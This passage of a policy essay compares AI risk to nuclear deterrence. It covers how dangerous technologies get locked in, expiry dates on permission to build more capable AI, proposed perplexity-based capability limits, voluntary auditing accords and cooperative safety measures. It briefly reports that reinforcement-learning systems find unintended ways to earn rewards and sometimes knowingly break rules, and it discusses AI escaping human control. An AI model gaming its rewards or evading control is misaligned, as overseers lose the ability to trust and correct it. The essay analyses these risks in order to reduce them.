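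Requiring everyone's consent would rule out every policy, because someone will object to any of them. Lackey's objection is therefore a better reason to let other countries help set the conditions for AI development than to give each of them a veto.

### How a temporary policy becomes permanent

The bishops expected deterrence to be transitional, but it is still in place after more than forty years. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the atomic bomb to explain how dangerous technologies become hard to give up. Rendall summarises the argument in a forum post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

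One cause was early disagreement. Many leading scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb threatened humanity, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, military and political arrangements depended on the weapons. This is an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about it to see why control is needed.

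The other cause is that people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, although a war with them would be far worse. People alive now get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. Rendall finds that many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as a distant danger they can do nothing about, whereas unemployment and inflation affect them now. Politicians with only a few years in office have the same reason to put off dealing with the danger, and so do their successors.

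Herzog (2025), in *Getting Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*, objects to treating the absence of war as proof that deterrence works, although each year without war looks like evidence for it. Weiner gives two examples of how close deterrence came to failing. Hydrogen bombs that fell by accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 probably should have exploded. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, but another officer would probably have reported an attack. Over the same decades, deterrence became "an elemental truth not open to meaningful doubt", according to *Reconsidering the morality of deterrence* (2019).

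Rendall doubts that learning to align superintelligence would end the danger from AI. Many people expect that it would, which would make AI less likely to follow this path. But alignment may be more like curing all disease than like curing polio, and a solution may not last. Rendall borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that discounts the future will always have a reason to climb one more rung.

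Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and a government accepts any risk of 1 percent or less. It would approve every generation, and after fifty generations the total risk would be about 39 percent. A limit on the total risk would prevent this, but people would still have to estimate the risk of each generation. A limit on the number of generations, or an end date, would be cruder but much easier to check.

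New START's limits had an expiry date, but permission to keep nuclear weapons did not, so the limits lapsed and the weapons remained. A provisional acceptance of AI risk should instead put the expiry date on permission to develop more capable systems, so that development continues only if governments decide to renew that permission.

An expiry date is useful only if the people who decide whether to renew permission are able to refuse. They are more likely to be able to refuse if they don't profit from continuing and the economy doesn't yet depend on the next system. They should also require positive evidence of safety, because a company may have avoided disasters only by luck. Even then, a government that expects its rival to continue will be tempted to renew permission whatever the evidence, so these measures work much better under an agreed pause or slowdown than in a race.

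### Conditions on AI development in late 2026

The most prominent proposal from an AI company to accept the risk only under certain conditions came from Altman and Brockman on 30 November 2026. They proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They thought the limits would be necessary even if alignment succeeded, because a system far beyond human understanding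 might also be beyond human control.

A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* as the shared measure, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the successive words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

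(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

For example, a model that gives three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 64. It predicts about as well as someone choosing at random among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for all developers. Every company could calculate the figure on the same text. But perplexity doesn't directly compare AI with people, so someone would still have to decide which value corresponds to too large a lead over human abilities.

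Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming, for instance, without making it better at predicting text.

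That last objection is particularly serious because reinforcement learning has its own safety problems. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn their rewards, and that some have knowingly broken rules to do so. A perplexity limit could therefore encourage progress through reinforcement learning, which is more dangerous than the kind of progress the limit would slow.

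A better measure than perplexity would not determine what counts as an adequate safeguard. Confidence in safety methods might grow because researchers had found good evidence for them, or only because nothing had gone wrong yet. In the second case, the limits would loosen for the same reason that people became complacent about deterrence.

The American government has obtained a different kind of commitment, a set of voluntary promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and a group of companies signed on 29 September. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the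 month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, after the deadline for hiring auditors.

| Arrangement | Who judges the condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The bishops' acceptance of deterrence | The Church | The Church withdraws its approval, and governments keep their weapons |
| The limits that Altman and Brockman propose | The developers, unless they hand the job to someone else | A developer should stay below the limit, but others can't force it to |
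| The White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | The company has broken a promise, but not necessarily a law |

Outside auditors are better than companies judging themselves, since they can discover things that the public can't. But a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same weakness. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Financial auditors at least have detailed standards and can face legal penalties.

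Quinlan's objection to the bishops' bluff also applies to all such promises. A promise to stop developing AI is empty if everyone knows the company will carry on whatever the auditors find. Aviation regulators solve this problem by grounding aircraft until the manufacturer has fixed the fault. An American regulator could do the same to an American AI system, but not to a Chinese one, and the American government might overrule the regulator for fear of falling behind.

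### Measures that help whatever the odds

Some precautions are worth taking whether the chance of losing control of AI is 1 percent or 50 percent. Goodin wanted extinction made impossible, and none of these precautions does that, but people who disagree about racing could still support them.

Crisis communication is probably the cheapest condition to meet. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link. A similar line for AI would let one government ask about a sudden cyberattack or a suspected intelligence explosion before deciding to attack. The equipment would cost very little. The larger drawback is that a government could use the line to lie, or to gain time while its project advanced. A government might also not answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call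 from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches would reduce the danger of an AI error starting a war. Several nuclear states have given assurances about this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to such a limit. Automatic retaliation protects a weaker state against an attack that kills its leaders, so giving it up would leave the state less secure unless it had some other protection, such as submarines that could survive the attack.

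Safety research helps both countries because neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about *permissive action links*, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to alignment in the same way, and to start by including Chinese experts in existing international discussions of AI safety. If one country solved part of the alignment problem, sharing its solution could make every other country's systems safer.

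In the earlier model of racing and pausing, when domination was a tenth as bad as extinction and each side had a 10 percent chance of losing control, the expected loss was 0.118 from racing and 0.190 × q from pausing, where q is the chance that the rival builds. If shared research halved both sides' chance of losing control, the losses would fall to about 0.069 and 0.145 × q, making both policies safer whatever the value of q.

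The research would also make racing relatively more attractive, because pausing would then be better only if q was below 48 percent, instead of 62 percent. This shift is reasonable if the research works. But suppose q is 50 percent and the government wrongly believes the risk has halved. It will race, with an expected loss of 0.118, when the expected loss from pausing was only 0.095. Safety research therefore needs independent testing as well as money and researchers. Sharing it carries another risk, because some methods for controlling AI also make it more useful, including to a government that wants to repress its own people.

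One way to apply Sagan's fourth principle is to protect people against biological weapons and cyberattacks so well that an attack would achieve little. Vaccines, disease monitoring and secure hospital networks would help against a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI system that had escaped control. They would also help in an ordinary epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if the AI danger turned out to be small. These defences are expensive, though, and would do less against a superintelligence that could find a kind of attack nobody had prepared for.
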